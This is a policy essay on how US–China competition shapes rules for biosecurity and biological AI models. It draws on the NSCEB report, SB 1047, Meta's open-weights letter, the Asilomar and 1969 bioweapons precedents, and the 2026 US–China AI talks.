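NSCEB calls a moratorium "essentially a stop-work order on innovation". In its view, scientists and officials resort to one when research has moved beyond the existing rules and the rules can't adapt. Its two examples are the pause that researchers called for in the early days of genetic engineering and the 2023 open letter on AI.

NSCEB argues that because China is advancing rapidly, the United States must not develop biosafety and biosecurity rules in "stops and starts". This is an argument against sudden pauses, but also for improving the rules before a crisis. Concern about China did not make NSCEB oppose regulation. The commission asked for $1.04 billion for safety, security and responsibility, and wanted a single new body to enforce the rules.

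NSCEB does not explain what the new body should do if it finds a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable. It says policies should reduce risks "while maximizing benefit" and should not stifle innovation. That approach works for most biotechnology, where better containment or screening can make useful research safer. It helps much less with a biological AI model that would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who downloaded it. Someone would have to decide whether to withhold the model's weights, and NSCEB's main argument about China would be a reason to publish them.

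### Whether arguments about China changed decisions

Officials and companies often mention China when they oppose or support a rule, but this does not show that China affected their decision. Better evidence would be the text of the rule, or a change of position that other reasons cannot explain.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk research is the clearest case involving biological AI. Its exemption for work done entirely on computers does not extend to projects with an "entity of concern", so the link to China is in the rule itself, not only in rhetoric. The policy shows that concern about rival countries determined whose computer-based work was limited. It does not show that competition weakened a general limit on such work, because officials might not have adopted one even without competition.

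A less direct example is California's SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take steps against catastrophic harms, including mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons. OpenAI opposed it, arguing in part that AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed a law that requires the largest developers to disclose how they assess such risks. The competitive argument may have helped defeat SB 1047, but the governor's stated reasons do not show that it did.

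Companies have also cited China in defense of open weights. In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China and would make the United States less likely to lead. The letter was about general-purpose models and also gave commercial reasons for openness. Meta had already been publishing weights for more than a year, so the letter is weak evidence that competition with China led to the policy.

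Some people instead cite Chinese models as a reason for more restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said in early 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than any other on Anthropic's test of whether models give out dangerous biological information. He did not think the model was dangerous yet, but he supported export controls on chips. The US government still restricts the most advanced chips but has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

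Similar evidence can support cooperation. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* points out that another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do, and concludes that the United States should develop shared safety practices with China. If Chinese developers publish models with weak safeguards, Americans benefit when those developers learn to build stronger safeguards.

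President Trump had insisted that regulating AI would slow American innovation and help China lead. Yet on 20 November 2026 he announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two weeks earlier, his administration had issued its stricter rules on DNA orders. He evidently accepts some limits despite his concern about competition, but he gave no details of the guardrails, and the DNA rules do not restrict AI models.

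There is no well-documented case of a developer publishing a hazardous biological model because it feared that a Chinese competitor would do so first. Developers make such decisions in private, so a case could have gone undocumented. Internal records showing that a developer shortened a biological test after a Chinese release would be much better evidence of competitive pressure than anything said at a hearing.

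### What earlier cases of restraint suggest

The pause in genetic engineering began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

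The United States kept its lead despite the pause. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the new methods, was founded in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists and their partners had made human insulin in bacteria. NSCEB itself says that America has led in biotechnology since the 1970s. The precautions may even have helped by reassuring the public, though American universities and investors probably mattered more.

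The 1974 pause would be harder to repeat with biological AI. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments then, most of them relied on public grants, and almost no companies had money at stake. Scientists could also restart a delayed experiment at any time, so they lost little by pausing. A developer that delays a model today may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The American decision to give up biological weapons is a better test of restraint toward a hostile rival. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive program without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers doubted that the weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the two-country model, the benefit was small and the shared risk was large,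 so restraint made sense whatever the Soviet Union did.

The decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

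People who distrust agreements with China can reasonably cite this history, because the treaty had no inspection system and the Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades. But the cheating does not show that Nixon was wrong to end the American offensive program. The United States still had its nuclear deterrent and its defensive research. The known deaths from the Sverdlovsk leak were among Soviet citizens, and an American offensive program would not have protected them or anyone else from it.

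Distrust also helped keep the Soviet program going, because a promise was not enough to convince Soviet officials that the United States had no program of its own. Ken Alibek, one of the Soviet program's senior officials, later said he had believed the United States was secretly running one until he visited American sites in December 1991. This resembles the version of the model in which each country restrains itself only if it trusts the other.

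The main difference is that an agreement to stop building all powerful biological AI models would mean giving up some medicines, which the United States did not have to do when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. The 1969 precedent therefore fits a narrow limit much better, such as withholding the few kinds of data or models that add a lot of danger and little medical value.

### The US–China talks on AI

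The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI risks in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. According to *China, US launch AI dialogue*, they then had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Bessent as saying the aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Analysts had named AI-designed bioweapons among the two leaders' shared worries.

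Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

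Trump and Xi described their aims for AI differently. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next US–China meeting, in Shenzhen, to produce an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Pre-release testing could include biological tests, but the plan as reported did not mention biology.

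The most definite result from Shenzhen concerned the military. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed a human must be involved in any major military operation. He added that the agreement would not affect the race for AI supremacy, and that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

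By late November, neither government had announced an agreement on AI and biology. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* lists biological weapons among the dangers that worry both countries, but a shared concern is much weaker than a commitment. Trump's "joint guardrails" could eventually cover biology, but he has not said what they will contain.

Experts disagree about how much to expect from US–China talks on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes two ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines on several subjects, including biosecurity. The article presents both as unrealistic for the next phase of talks.

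McGuire himself has said that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he explains that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. This weakens Bessent's argument that a lead gives the United States bargaining power. A lead may persuade China to negotiate, but China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

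There are also practical obstacles. Triolo points out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to make policy. Political support in Washington is uncertain. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to talks but needed to see the details, while others feared they could backfire.

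According to Roytburg, Amodei has suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China could probably both sign such a ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits these weapons however they are made. For the same reason, the ban would add little unless it also specified what governments must do to stop terrorists and other private users.

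An incident channel could be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance that it covered biology. For example, an American developer might discover that someone had used its model to plan a biological attack and had ordered DNA from a supplier in China. A warning through the channel could let Chinese officials stop the order. Neither country would have to reveal how its models work or slow their development, so the two should be able to cooperate in this way even if the race continues.
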